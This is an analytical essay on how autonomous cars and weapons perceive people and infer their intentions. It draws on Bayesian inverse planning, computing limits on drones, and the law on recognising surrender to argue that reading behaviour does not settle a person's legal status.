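# The gap between what autonomous systems can do and what they understand of human behaviour

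## What does a machine have to understand about people before it acts on them?

An autonomous system is a machine that, once started, senses its surroundings and chooses actions without a person approving each one. Examples include self-driving cars, some drones and some weapons. These systems can detect a person and respond within a fraction of a second, but they are much worse at telling what the person is doing. This gap matters most in road traffic and in war, where misreading a person's behaviour can be fatal.

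A practical definition of understanding is enough here. A machine understands a piece of behaviour to the extent that its own actions change in the right way when the meaning of that behaviour changes, even if the person's movements stay much the same. For example, a car understands something about pedestrians in this sense, whatever happens inside it, if it slows for one who is about to step off the kerb but keeps its speed past one who is waiting for a bus.

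The usual definition of an autonomous weapon does not require it to understand people at all. It requires only that the weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Lundgren and Wood (2026) point out in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that this definition covers mechanical devices, including landmines, as well as weapons that run on artificial intelligence. By contrast, British military doctrine in 2017 reserved "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher-level intent", which allowed the government to state that it had no fully autonomous weapons. A later document softened the wording.

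Most autonomous weapons in service attack missiles, radars or warships, usually where there are no civilians, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war. The ICRC also sees militaries loosening those limits. In August 2026 the ICRC and the United Nations jointly warned that the world was "dangerously close" to machines targeting humans autonomously (Al-Monitor, 2026).

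### The action loop

Autonomous cars and weapons follow much the same cycle. Sensors take a reading (light, heat, a radar echo). Software sorts the reading into a category, such as "pedestrian" or "incoming missile". A decision stage picks an action for that category, the machine carries it out, and the sensors take the next reading. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) notes that both use very similar computer vision, though the training data may differ.

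An autonomous weapon carries out the sorting and deciding stages by comparing its sensor readings with a target profile that people chose in advance, for instance the shape, speed and infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. It strikes when the readings fit the profile, so the person who launches it does not know exactly who or what it will hit, or when. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships, has worked in roughly this way since 1980. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes how it searches, detects, evaluates threats, tracks, fires and checks the result with no operator input during the engagement.

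Speed is useful in such a loop. A car at 60 km/h travels 16.7 metres during a one-second decision but only 1.7 metres if the decision takes a tenth of a second, a saving of about three car lengths. But if the sorting stage has classified a child who is about to run after a ball as "pedestrian, standing still", a faster loop only reaches the same wrong category sooner. The machine can use the time it saves to observe the child again, and the next half-second of movement may reveal the child's intention, but this helps only if the software can distinguish what different movements mean.

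In *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy*, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman objects that promoters of military automation treat speed as a proxy for the validity of the analysis. She finds a similar confusion in the word "accuracy", which can mean that a weapon hits what someone pointed it at, or that what it hit was a legitimate target. Making a weapon better at hitting its target does not make the choice of target more legitimate. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism recorded 3,341 deaths from United States drone strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2015. It classed 52 of the dead as high-profile targets, 534 as civilians and, counted separately, 190 as children. It classed the remaining 2,565, more than three quarters, as "other". Human crews flew those drones remotely, so the figures are not evidence about autonomous weapons as such, but they do show that a missile can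 go where its operators send it while the status of the people it kills remains unknown.

### Four tasks, one man with his arms up

A man in a war zone with both arms above his head may be surrendering, waving for help or stretching his back.

The machine first has to detect whether a person is present. It can determine this from the sensor data, and more light or a sharper lens makes that easier. It then has to recognise the movement, which here means reporting that the arms have gone up and are staying up. It can still do this from the sensor data, but it needs a few seconds of images instead of one, and a view of the whole body.

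The third task, intent inference, means estimating what a person is trying to do from what can be observed of them and their situation. All three of the man's possible intentions produce the same posture, so a better picture of the posture cannot distinguish between them. Information about his surroundings and earlier actions could, such as whether he has just thrown down a rifle, has an injured companion beside him, or has been digging all morning. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), an essay by a former US Ranger platoon leader, gives the harsher example of a child crouching at a roadside, who may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb.

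The fourth task is to assign the person a status under the law of war, which determines whether anyone may attack them. The basic rule, called distinction, allows attacks only on combatants, civilians directly taking part in the fighting, and military objectives. An exception protects combatants who are *hors de combat* ("out of the fight"). The ICRC's short definition covers combatants who are in the enemy's power, who clearly express an intention to surrender, or who cannot defend themselves because they are wounded, sick or unconscious, provided they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape.

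Knowing the man's intention is not enough to determine his legal status. A soldier stretching his back is a lawful target even though he is harmless for the moment, while a farmer making the same movement is not. A soldier waving to his comrades for help remains a combatant unless his injuries have put him out of action. The law protects an unconscious soldier, who has no intention at all. The fourth task therefore requires facts about the person that his movements and aims don't supply, and then a legal judgement on those facts. Sari notes that the duty to verify a target before attacking it combines factual and legal findings, and applies to the actual person or object selected, which may not be known until after an autonomous weapon is launched. The ICRC adds that a person's status can change rapidly before a strike.

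This also explains why a machine like the Phalanx can do its job without understanding intentions. A missile closing on a ship is a military objective by its nature, so detecting it correctly almost settles whether it is a lawful target. Detecting a person correctly still leaves that question open.

Driving is easier in one respect, because a car must avoid hitting anyone and so does not need to perform the fourth task. If the man with raised arms is standing in the road, braking is sensible under nearly every interpretation of his behaviour. A weapon that has to choose between firing and holding fire has no option that is sensible under so many interpretations.

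Surrender, panic and civilian status make the later tasks especially hard. A fighter who surrenders is telling the enemy that he is giving up the fight, which works only if the enemy understands him. In a panic, fear overtakes deliberate choice, so people may run, freeze or follow one another in ways that reveal little about what they would otherwise want to do. Civilian status is a legal standing rather than a behaviour, and no particular clothing confers it. A civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities remains a civilian but loses protection from attack while doing so.

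The surrender example is fairly realistic. Ukraine says it captured more than 250 Russian soldiers in an operation in the Donbas with the help of ground robots it had set down behind Russian lines, according to *Ukraine-Krieg* (2026) in the German newspaper Walsroder Zeitung. People steered those robots by remote control.

### Three ways to get it wrong

Suppose a weapon kills the man, and he was surrendering. There are several possible explanations, and they call for different repairs.

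The system may have failed to detect the man because smoke hid him or his body was no warmer than the wall behind him. Better sensors or a different viewing angle may fix this sensing failure. Alternatively, the system may have detected him but mistaken his raised arms for the start of a throw. Fixing that error, if it can be fixed, depends on training data, context and better inference.

The last possibility, which is easier to overlook, is that the system detected the man, reported "arms raised" correctly and even rated surrender as the likeliest explanation, but nothing in its instructions connected that report to holding fire. The target profile listed a human shape inside a certain area, and the man matched it. Better perception would not fix this failure, and a test of posture recognition would not reveal it, because the system would pass. An investigator has to ask what the machine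 does with each thing it recognises. In some weapons, recognition will have no effect on what the machine does. A landmine is the extreme case because it responds to pressure or contact, and no gesture can affect it.

### False alarms and misses

A recognition system can raise a false alarm, reporting something that is not there, or miss something that is. Who each error harms depends on what the system is looking for. If it looks for surrender, a miss can kill someone who has surrendered, while a false alarm spares an enemy who is still fighting and may go on to kill someone. If it looks for fighters, a false alarm can kill a civilian.

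Designers can reduce one error by accepting more of the other. A weapon that attacks only when it calculates at least a 99 per cent probability that someone is a fighter will strike fewer civilians, but let more fighters go, than one with a threshold of 80 per cent. No threshold eliminates both errors as long as some fighters and civilians look alike in the sensor data. Where to set it depends on how one weighs the two harms, which cannot be determined from that data.

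The problem is worse when the people a system is looking for are rare. Suppose a weapon observes 1,000 people in a town, of whom 20 are fighters. Its software correctly flags 19 of the 20 and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other 980. It has classified about 98 per cent of people correctly, but 2 per cent of 980 is about 20, so roughly half of the people it has flagged are civilians. A single accuracy figure can hide this, so it is important to know both error rates and how common fighters are. Bayesian inference is the standard method for taking such background rates into account.

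### Can anyone specify the conditions in advance?

Suchman and Jutta Weber think these difficulties go deeper than engineering problems that will be solved with time. Their *Human–machine autonomies* (2016) starts from the premise that killing in war can be lawful only where it is possible to tell combatants from non-combatants. Suchman sets out the rest of the reasoning in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction* (2016), a briefing paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons.

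Suchman argues that rules for soldiers never describe every situation in which they apply. Soldiers must bring their own ability to recognise when a rule applies. The law does not spell out that ability either. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions essentially defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant, which gives a programmer little to work with. A machine's designers, however, must specify in advance and unambiguously the conditions under which it acts. This is possible for an assembly-line robot because engineers have arranged its surroundings to suit its sensors. Nobody can arrange a battlefield that way, and the enemy will work hard to upset whatever the designers assumed. Suchman concludes that the problem is unsolvable and that states should prohibit autonomous weapons.

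One reply is that engineers no longer build these systems rule by rule. In machine learning, developers supply many examples, usually labelled with the right answers, and a training procedure adjusts the software until its outputs fit, so nobody writes a rule for raised arms. The system may pick up regularities that its developers could not have put into words, which resembles the unspoken competence that Suchman credits to soldiers.

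Suchman anticipated this objection and answered in a footnote that learning systems still depend on data in a specified format rather than open-ended input. That answer is weak on its own, because video is also a fixed format and almost any scene fits into it. Video does exclude what a soldier may know from other sources, such as a villager's warning that morning, but a designer could add some of those sources.

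Suchman's later study of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to automate the analysis of drone video, provides a stronger answer. People labelled the 150,000 images in the first training set by hand, using 38 categories. They still had to choose the categories and decide which images belonged in each, so they were specifying what the system should recognise through examples instead of in the program. Examples are also scarce where they matter most. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said in 2017 that such systems can learn traffic far more easily than terrorism, because traffic happens every day and terrorism is very rare. Examples of people surrendering to a drone are presumably scarce too.

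The claim of impossibility looks too strong. Suchman wrote in 2016 that there was no evidence of progress on situational awareness, but general-purpose AI models can now take an image that nobody planned for and describe what the people in it may be doing, and why. Testing can show whether they do this reliably enough to make life-and-death decisions, but an argument about the nature of rules cannot. Ramos's formula that "AI computes; it does not judge" has the same weakness. If a system could tell surrendering from stretching as well as a good soldier does, the man in the field would have little reason to care whether that counted as judgment.

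The argument still holds for the step from reading a person's behaviour to acting on it. Suppose the software reports a 70 per cent chance that the man is surrendering. Before launch, someone must have decided whether the weapon's instructions cover surrender at all, and whether 70 per cent is enough to hold fire. Developers could also train the system to make that step by imitating experienced soldiers, but then someone must decide which soldiers to imitate and which of their choices were right. Either way, people make the decision in advance, without having seen the man.

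## How does a machine infer what a person intends?

Instructions written before launch can respond only to what the software reports about a person, so it matters how the software arrives at that report. Most systems do this in stages. *From Camera-Based Sensing to Reasoning* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reviews camera systems that protect pedestrians and cyclists, and arranges the stages as a chain from detection through tracking and movement prediction to intent. To see what each stage contributes, suppose a camera at a military checkpoint films a man running towards it.

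### From pixels to a sentence

A person detector takes a single image and outputs a rectangle around each person it finds, a label such as "pedestrian" or "cyclist", and a confidence score. This output leaves out each person's posture, direction and everything they did before the image was taken. Detectors also find some people less reliably than others. Zhang and colleagues list wheelchair users, who sit low in the image, and people whose luggage or umbrellas change their outline. Some newer detectors accept a written description of a category they never trained on, which helps with these rarer cases.

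Tracking software then links the rectangles from successive images into one path per person. It can swap two people's identities when they pass close to each other or behind an obstacle. If one of them has just put down a rifle, the system may attribute that action to the other.

Pose estimation reduces the body to a stick figure, a list of coordinates for joints such as the wrists, elbows and knees. It leaves out whatever the person is holding, and it can include joints that the camera never saw. According to *CJRR-Net* (2026), when much of the body is hidden, the estimate depends more on what the software has learned about typical bodies than on the image. If a wall hides a running man's hands, the stick figure may still have hands, roughly where a runner's hands usually are. Some methods report which joints are visible, and a weapon that reacts to hands would need that information. Pose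 estimation also has difficulty with bodies that differ from the standard skeleton, and many people in war zones have such bodies. *Topology-Unified 2D Pose Estimation across Intact, Residual and Prosthetic Limbs* (2026) addresses this problem.

An action recogniser looks at several frames together and outputs a short description, such as "running". According to *Action100M* (2026), earlier training collections mostly covered narrow subjects such as cooking or toy assembly, with fewer than a million examples each. That project assembled on the order of 100 million examples and used AI models rather than people to label them. Software trained this way can score how well a clip matches any phrase an operator types in, so it no longer has to choose from a fixed list. If an operator typed "surrendering", the score would reflect how closely the clip resembles others that the labelling models described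 in similar words. If those models tended to mistake surrender for waving, the recogniser would learn the same mistake.

Trajectory prediction software uses the person's recent positions to estimate several paths he might take next. *Data-Driven Trajectory Prediction via Probabilistic Modes and Constrained Optimization* (2026) treats each path as one plausible way of behaving. In a common test, the software receives 3.2 seconds of a pedestrian's movement and predicts the next 4.8. The best methods in Zhang and colleagues' review come within about 0.21 metres on average, though the scoring counts only the closest of 20 guesses. For the running man, one path might end at the barrier and another might turn into a side street. The software doesn't predict why he would take either path, and a man who is attacking and a man who is fleeing could both run to the barrier.

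*Decoding Pedestrian Crossing Intention from Egocentric Vision via Vision Language Models* (2026) describes the typical design of software for recognising intent, in which a classifier receives the person's tracked path, their body pose and the vehicle's own motion, then chooses among a few states that its designers defined beforehand. In traffic these are often just "will cross" and "will not cross". This choice is closer to a forecast of the person's next movement than to an account of what they want, though the forecast may be enough for a car.

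Vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, can describe a scene without a designer's list of what to look for. A description might include a man running towards a barrier and looking back at smoke, whereas the earlier stages would include the smoke only if a designer had decided in advance that it mattered. Context of this kind improves predictions. *Pedestrian Intention Prediction via Vision-Language Foundation Models* (Azarmi, Rezaei and Wang, 2025) tested whether such models could predict if pedestrians were about to cross. Accuracy rose by up to 19.8 per cent when the prompts took account of time and included the car's speed and changes in speed, none of which is visible in the pedestrian's body.

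A sentence leaves something out too. "He is running from the smoke" gives one explanation, and does not include how likely the others were.

### Working backwards from the movement

A standard way of weighing the explanations comes from Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*. Planning starts with a goal and works out which actions would achieve it. Inverse planning starts with the actions and works back to the goal. For each goal on a list, it asks how likely a person with that goal would be to act this way, and how likely the goal was to begin with. Bayes' rule combines the two answers:

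P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The vertical bar means "given", and ∝ means "is proportional to". P(goal) is the prior, the probability of the goal before anyone has seen the person act. P(actions | goal) is the likelihood. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood for each goal, then dividing each product by the sum of all the products so that the results add up to 1, gives the posterior, the probability of each goal after seeing the actions. In the full version, every term also depends on the surroundings, because the same detour can suggest different goals in an open field and beside a wall.

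Calculating the likelihood requires a theory of how people act. Baker and colleagues assume that people are roughly rational, meaning that they tend to choose steps that reach the goal with little effort. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × value), where the value is higher the less effort it should take to reach the goal after that action. The number β sets how consistently the person chooses the best option, from choosing at random when β is zero to nearly always choosing the best when β is high.

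To test this, the researchers showed 16 volunteers a dot moving through simple mazes with three marked destinations, A, B and C. They described the dot as an intelligent alien, paused the animation partway, and asked how likely each destination was. The most informative mazes had a wall with a gap that offered a short cut to B. When the dot went around the wall instead, volunteers rated A almost twice as likely as B, although the dot's latest steps fitted both equally well.

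A model in which the dot could occasionally change destination matched the volunteers' average ratings with a correlation of 0.97, but a crude rule that looked only at the dot's latest move reached 0.96. The full calculation helped mainly in ambiguous cases, such as the gap in the wall. These cases also matter most at a checkpoint, where conditions are less favourable than in the experiment. The volunteers knew that the dot had a destination and what the three candidates were. The correlation also measures agreement with human judgement, which may be wrong.

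Engineers still use the approach. *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* (2025), for instance, applies it to predicting movement when the destinations are unknown.

### The running man, with numbers

Suppose there has been shelling nearby. Of the people who approach the checkpoint, 99 per cent are fleeing danger and 1 per cent are attacking. An attacker runs with probability 0.9 and a person fleeing runs with probability 0.6. These figures are invented to illustrate the rule.

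| Goal | Prior | Probability of running | Prior × probability | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 1.5% |
| Flight | 0.99 | 0.6 | 0.594 | 98.5% |

Of 10,000 people, 100 would be attackers and 9,900 would be fleeing. Of these, 90 attackers and 5,940 fleeing people would run, so only 90 of the 6,030 runners would be attackers.

The running therefore raises the probability of an attack only slightly, from 1 per cent to about 1.5 per cent. An attacker is only one and a half times as likely to run as someone fleeing, and that ratio determines how far the evidence can move the estimate.

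The system would need to observe behaviour 99 times as common among attackers as among people fleeing before the probability of attack reached even 50 per cent. Suppose the man also ignores a shouted order to stop, and attackers do this three times as often as people fleeing. If the two signs are independent, the probability rises only to about 4 per cent.

The prior has a larger effect. If a credible warning had raised it to 20 per cent, the same running would give a probability of 27 per cent. Someone has to supply the prior, because it is not in the video of the man.

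### Where the inference breaks down

Different intentions often produce the same movement. Raised arms, for example, might mean surrender or a stretch. If attackers and people fleeing ran equally often, seeing someone run would not change the estimate at all, however long the camera recorded. A careless design can hide this problem by counting the same fact repeatedly. If the software treated every video frame of the running man as new, independent evidence, it would multiply the odds of an attack by 1.5 each time, and its estimate would pass 50 per cent at the twelfth frame, after less than half a second of ordinary video.

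The list of possible goals may also omit the person's actual goal. On a quiet morning at the same checkpoint, 1 per cent of those approaching might be attacking, 1 per cent fleeing, and the other 98 per cent doing something else, such as catching a bus or meeting a relative. If one in ten of these others runs, the chance that a runner is an attacker is about 8 per cent. But a system whose list contains only "attack" and "flight" must divide all the probability between them, so it puts the chance of attack at 60 per cent. Its output would not reveal the mistake, because the two probabilities still add up to 100 per cent.

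Designers can add a category for "other", but then they have to estimate how often people with unspecified goals run. They cannot list every possible goal either. Baker and colleagues point out that an infinite number of goals can explain any behaviour, and that a sufficiently complicated goal will always fit better than a simple one. Their method therefore gives complicated goals a lower prior probability. Seeing a person repeatedly also helps, although a system at a checkpoint usually sees a man run towards it only once. In another experiment by Baker and colleagues, volunteers became more confident that a dot was making a deliberate stop when it passed through the same out-of-the-way spot from several starting points.

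*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone cannot separate what a person wants from how well they pursue it. This problem would remain even if a system could watch the person forever. Suppose a man runs straight at soldiers who are pointing rifles at him. He may want to attack them and be doing so competently, or he may want safety and have chosen a terrible way of reaching it.

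Their proof assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Call this pattern of behaviour π. It results from what the person wants, a reward function R, and how the person turns wants into actions, a planner p, so that p(R) = π. The observer has to recover R from π. But for any R, some planner produces π, such as one that ignores R and always outputs π. So even complete knowledge of the person's behaviour doesn't rule out any set of wants.

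When several explanations fit the same evidence, scientists usually choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work for inferring what a person wants. Any sensible explanation of a person's behaviour can be doubly reversed, so that the person wants the exact opposite and reliably chooses whatever serves those wants worst. The two reversals cancel out, so the new explanation predicts the same behaviour, and it is hardly longer because it adds only two minus signs. The explanation that a person wants nothing and just happens to act this way is among the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without a full proof, that any explanation a human would accept is more complicated than these absurd ones.

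This result matters less for a car than for a weapon. The rival explanations all predict the same behaviour, so a car that only has to predict whether a pedestrian will step off the kerb can use any of them. A weapon that has to determine whether the running man means harm needs the correct one, because the explanations differ on what he intends.

### What people add, and when it fails

People make such judgements all the time and often agree with one another. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they did not get from observation alone. One might be that people generally want to stay alive, and another that they don't reliably choose the worst available action. The second is enough to dismiss the reversed explanation.

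With assumptions like these, inverse planning describes human judgement fairly well. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* reports that such models can closely match how people infer one another's beliefs, preferences, costs and habits, and that even a single action can change an observer's estimate. People also combine the movement they see with prior expectations. In the experiments of *What Are They Up To?*, the two interacted, and the balance between them depended on the kind of intention observers were judging.

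Engineers can give a machine the same help by writing the assumptions into the priors and the value of β, or by training the system on human descriptions of behaviour, which presumably contain many of those assumptions. Machines may therefore still be able to infer intentions despite Armstrong and Mindermann's result, but their conclusions will depend on assumptions that came from people, and will be wrong where those assumptions are wrong.

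The assumptions can fail at a checkpoint. Baker and colleagues' model assumes that the person knows the layout of the maze. The running man may have come round a corner without knowing that there was a checkpoint, or he may be deaf and not have heard the order to stop. A model that assumes he knew about the checkpoint and heard the order will infer defiance from his continued running. Fear can also make people act against their own aims, so assuming that they are roughly rational can mislead.

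Assumptions also differ between societies. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 comparison in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. A system whose designers and training data come from one country may apply that country's explanations to people's behaviour in a war in another.

An enemy can deliberately exploit the system's assumptions. If attackers learn that running arouses suspicion, most will walk. Suppose only 30 per cent of them still run. With the other figures unchanged, running now lowers the probability of an attack to about 0.5 per cent. A system that still uses the old figure of 90 per cent will wrongly rate people who run as more likely to attack than people who walk.

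### What fits on board

Weighing many explanations in context takes computing power, and a drone must carry its computer and the battery that runs it. In *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026) calculated how fast various chips could run vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions directly into movements. They compared models by number of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

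| Model size | Jetson Thor (inside the robot) | B100 (data centre) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion parameters | 19 decisions a second | 314 |
| 9.1 billion | 3.9 | 74 |
| 16.7 billion | 2.1 | 40 |
| 81.3 billion | does not run | 9.6 |

Jiang and colleagues treat ten decisions a second as acceptable for real-time use, and only the smallest of these four models reaches that rate on the robot's own computer. Smaller models are usually less accurate, so limiting a model's size tends to limit its accuracy too. The speeds are theoretical maximums. When the researchers compared their method with a real system on another chip, the system reached between 73 and 83 per cent of the predicted speed.

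Processing past events also takes a lot of computation. When the smallest model has to take 1,000 earlier moments into account, it slows to 1.3 decisions a second on the robot's computer. This is a problem for inferring intent, because what a person did a minute ago often distinguishes one intention from another.

Describing a scene also takes longer than reacting to it. On the drone computer in *LiteVLA-H* (2026), a movement command takes 51 milliseconds, while a description of one to three sentences takes 150 to 165. The system runs the two processes at different rates so that descriptions do not delay the movement commands. The drone can issue about three commands in the time it needs for one description, so the description it is working from may already be out of date.

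Reported delays vary widely. In *Stress-Query and Temporal Reliability of Vision-Language Models as copilots* (2026), an uncompressed 11-billion-parameter model on a power-limited computer took an average of 31 seconds per question, by which time the drone had left its safety zone. The model was too big for the computer's graphics memory. In *Cloud, Edge, or Split?* (Azimi, Farahani and colleagues, 2026), a model about forty times smaller still took 2.76 seconds to answer each question about a photograph of a power line or a bridge.

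*VLA-AN* (2025) used careful engineering to make models of 2 to 7 billion parameters run seven to nine times faster on a small drone computer. *A Hierarchical Onboard Vision-Language-Navigation Framework for Aerial Robots in Complex Environments* (2026) reports 0.032 seconds per token (a word or part of a word) for a 2-billion-parameter model on the same type of computer, and 0.110 seconds for a heavier one. At those speeds, a 20-token sentence takes 0.6 to 2.2 seconds, not counting the time to process the image. A man running at five metres a second covers 3 to 11 metres in that time.

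Onboard models will keep improving, so the slowest figures are not a fixed limit. But many of the same techniques also speed up the larger models in data centres, so the gap may well persist. Zhang and colleagues warn that compressing a model aggressively can lose the fine details of position and timing that judgements about pedestrians depend on.

The alternative is to send the images to a larger computer elsewhere. In Azimi and colleagues' tests, a server responded in 0.77 seconds over a good mobile connection and 3.87 seconds over a poor one, while the onboard computer took 2.73 seconds. In war, the enemy may jam the connection completely.

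The AI models that best describe unfamiliar scenes mostly run in data centres. So their performance on a photograph of the running man is weak evidence of what a small drone, cut off from its operators, could work out about him in the second before it acts.

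## Why is surrender hard for a machine to recognise?

Surrender is hard for a machine to recognise largely because it depends on what each side knows about the other. It ought to be one of the easier intentions to infer, since a soldier who surrenders, unlike the running man at the checkpoint, wants the other side to know his intention. He may drop his rifle, leave cover and raise his hands so that nobody can mistake him.

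### What the law requires

The main rule is Article 41 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. It forbids attacks on anyone "who is recognized or who, in the circumstances, should be recognized" as hors de combat. This includes soldiers who are surrendering, provided they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape.

Article 41 of the protocol protects anyone who "should be recognized" as hors de combat, whether or not the attacker noticed. A soldier who raises his hands in plain view is protected even from an enemy who fails to understand the gesture. Umbrello and Wood (2021) point this out in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status*, and add that an attack is a war crime under the protocol only if the attacker knows that the victim is hors de combat. An army whose machine misses an obvious surrender and attacks could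 therefore breach Article 41 without anyone having committed that crime.

The article does not specify who must recognise a surrender when no soldier is present, or whether a weapon must be able to do so. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015) uses the example of a torpedo, which may run for up to forty minutes before it hits a ship. The ship could surrender in that time. Sparrow would then call its sinking a tragedy, but would not blame the person who fired if, at launch, the ship was a legitimate target and had given no sign of surrendering.

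Sparrow describes such a weapon as being on a "tight leash". On a "long leash", a weapon searches a wide area for a long time and attacks targets that no person selected. Nobody has checked whether a particular target has surrendered, so only the machine could detect a surrender. If it can't, Sparrow suggests, launching it may breach the duty to take reasonable precautions. It may also breach the ban on denying quarter, which means ordering that there be no survivors. That depends on whether the ban requires armies to keep surrender possible or only forbids them to rule it out deliberately.

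### Seeing the signal

Sparrow gives two reasons why machines would struggle with surrender, and the first is perception. Finding an enemy soldier may be fairly simple, because a weapon could look for a heat source the size of a human body within half a metre of the radar reflection of a firearm. It is much harder to tell that the soldier has dropped the firearm, left cover and put his hands up, because the machine then has to follow what he is doing.

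In 2015 Sparrow wrote that even the most sophisticated computer vision could not reliably recognise objects in real time from a moving system in natural light. That assessment is out of date, since action recognisers and vision-language models can now pick out raised arms in ordinary video. Smoke, darkness and distance still hide hands, but engineers can measure these weaknesses and work on them. Unlike Suchman, Sparrow accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated machine could in principle recognise surrender if people can.

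The second reason is that the signals vary. A tank crew that wants to surrender typically turns the turret to the rear, opens the hatches, and climbs onto the tank or stands beside it. A submarine surfaces and flies a white flag while its crew gathers on deck, or it announces its surrender by underwater telephone. Warships use flags and lights. Aircraft in combat have no widely agreed way to surrender. Conventions also differ between countries, so the two sides in a war may not share them.

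Sparrow thinks machines could plausibly learn the surrender signals of tanks and ships, which are fairly standard and easy to see. Infantry in a town or a jungle are the hardest case, because visibility is poor and soldiers improvise their signals. A list of approved gestures would leave out some of these soldiers. A machine would have to recognise that an unfamiliar action, such as waving a bedsheet, is meant as surrender, so Sparrow treats the problem as one of recognising intentions.

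### Three intentions

In Sparrow's analysis, someone who surrenders has three intentions: to stop fighting and place himself under the enemy's control, to signal this, and to signal it in such a way that failing to notice would be negligent or unreasonable.

A soldier who has decided to give up but is hiding in a cellar has only the first intention. If he waves a handkerchief from the cellar window at dusk, hoping that someone may see it, he has the first two. If he walks into the open, throws down his rifle and stands with his hands up, he has all three. Sparrow includes the third because surrender works somewhat like a promise, which creates an obligation simply because someone makes it. A soldier who expresses surrender is no longer a legitimate target, so he has to express it in a way the enemy can't reasonably ignore.

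This argument has held up better than the one about computer vision, but recognising surrender requires less of a machine than it may seem to. Article 41 protects a person who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender. A machine therefore has to recognise what the person is expressing and then watch for hostile acts, without working out what they secretly want. Current software might manage this in typical cases.

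The third intention raises a difficulty that better inference would not remove. To make his surrender unmistakable, a soldier has to know what the observer can notice. He can guess what a human enemy would notice, because he would notice much the same things himself. But he may not know whether a machine has a microphone, or whether anyone is watching through its camera. A thermal camera, which registers heat instead of colour, might show a white cloth and a green one much alike. He also cannot know whether the machine is programmed to hold fire when it detects a white flag.

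A soldier could surrender in a way that any human enemy would understand and still be shot by an autonomous weapon. The treaty's words "should be recognized" seem to protect him even then, because the attacker chose to send a machine that could not notice his surrender. But the treaty's drafters were not writing about such machines, and a lawyer could argue that "in the circumstances" includes the limits of the weapon.

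### When the signal may be false

Perfidy means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by abusing trust in the law's protection, and feigned surrender is the standard example. Feigned surrender endangers everyone who surrenders later, because soldiers who have seen comrades shot while accepting a surrender are less likely to accept the next one.

Sparrow holds that an attacker may sometimes fire on people who appear to be surrendering, if it is reasonable to conclude that they are faking. To make that judgement, a machine would have to distinguish real from feigned intentions, which is much harder than recognising a signal of surrender.

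A machine that always accepts the signal avoids that problem, but its enemies can exploit it. Soldiers it catches in the open could raise their hands, wait for it to leave and pick up their rifles again. Sparrow notes that if the machine sent back no video and was later destroyed, the deception might never be discovered.

A machine built to detect fake surrenders may kill people who have really surrendered. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 soldiers raise their hands, 950 sincerely and 50 as a trick. The software detects 80 per cent of the tricks and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the sincere soldiers. If it fires on everyone it flags, it shoots 40 soldiers who were faking and 95 who had surrendered. Real error rates may be higher, because a soldier who is faking tries to move exactly as a sincere one would.

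A group's past behaviour helps a machine only a little in judging whether a surrender is genuine. If the group raises its hands and then opens fire as soon as the machine breaks off its attack, the machine could plausibly recognise the deception. But if the same group raises its hands again an hour later, Sparrow argues, firing on it would require great confidence that the first surrender was a trick and that the second is one too. One man may have fired the first time against the wishes of the others.

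A soldier who trusts a false white flag may die, whereas an uncrewed machine risks only itself by holding fire. The machine can keep watching and wait for a hostile act, which would end the person's protection under Article 41. That is a good reason not to let machines override a clear surrender, although soldiers who escape by faking surrender may kill someone the next day.

A trick that only destroys a robot may not be perfidy, since the definition covers killing, injuring or capturing an enemy. But Sparrow treats deceiving a machine in this way as illegal.

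### Nobody there to take prisoners

An autonomous weapon that accepts a surrender probably can't disarm the prisoners and lead them away, as a soldier could. Sparrow argues that if no troops are nearby to take custody, people who have surrendered to the machine would be entitled to take up arms again after a reasonable time. Surrendering would then protect them from attack without taking them out of the war. Each side might come to suspect that every surrender to a machine is a trick, which Sparrow says would be disastrous.

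Sparrow also considers a view he attributes to the military ethicist Stephen Coleman, that nobody can surrender unless a unit is present that can accept the surrender and take control of the prisoners. On this view, a machine that could not do so would not need to recognise surrender, because nobody could surrender to it. Sparrow replies that the same view would rule out using such a machine with little human supervision, because the enemy would have no way to surrender. The wording of Article 41 also counts against using this view to excuse an attack, since it refers to whether the person has clearly expressed an intention to surrender and does not mention acceptance.

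Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, reports that at most 12 fighters hold 5 to 10 kilometres in some sectors of the Ukrainian front. If a drone finds a man with his hands up two kilometres away, such a unit may have nobody to send to take him prisoner.

### Soldiers who are helpless but have not surrendered

Umbrello and Wood argue that Article 41 may protect some soldiers who make no gesture of surrender. In their main example, a column of tanks in the desert meets enemy infantry who have rifles but no anti-tank weapons and no radio. Umbrello and Wood conclude that these soldiers, although healthy and armed, are already hors de combat because they are in the power of the tank crews and cannot harm them.

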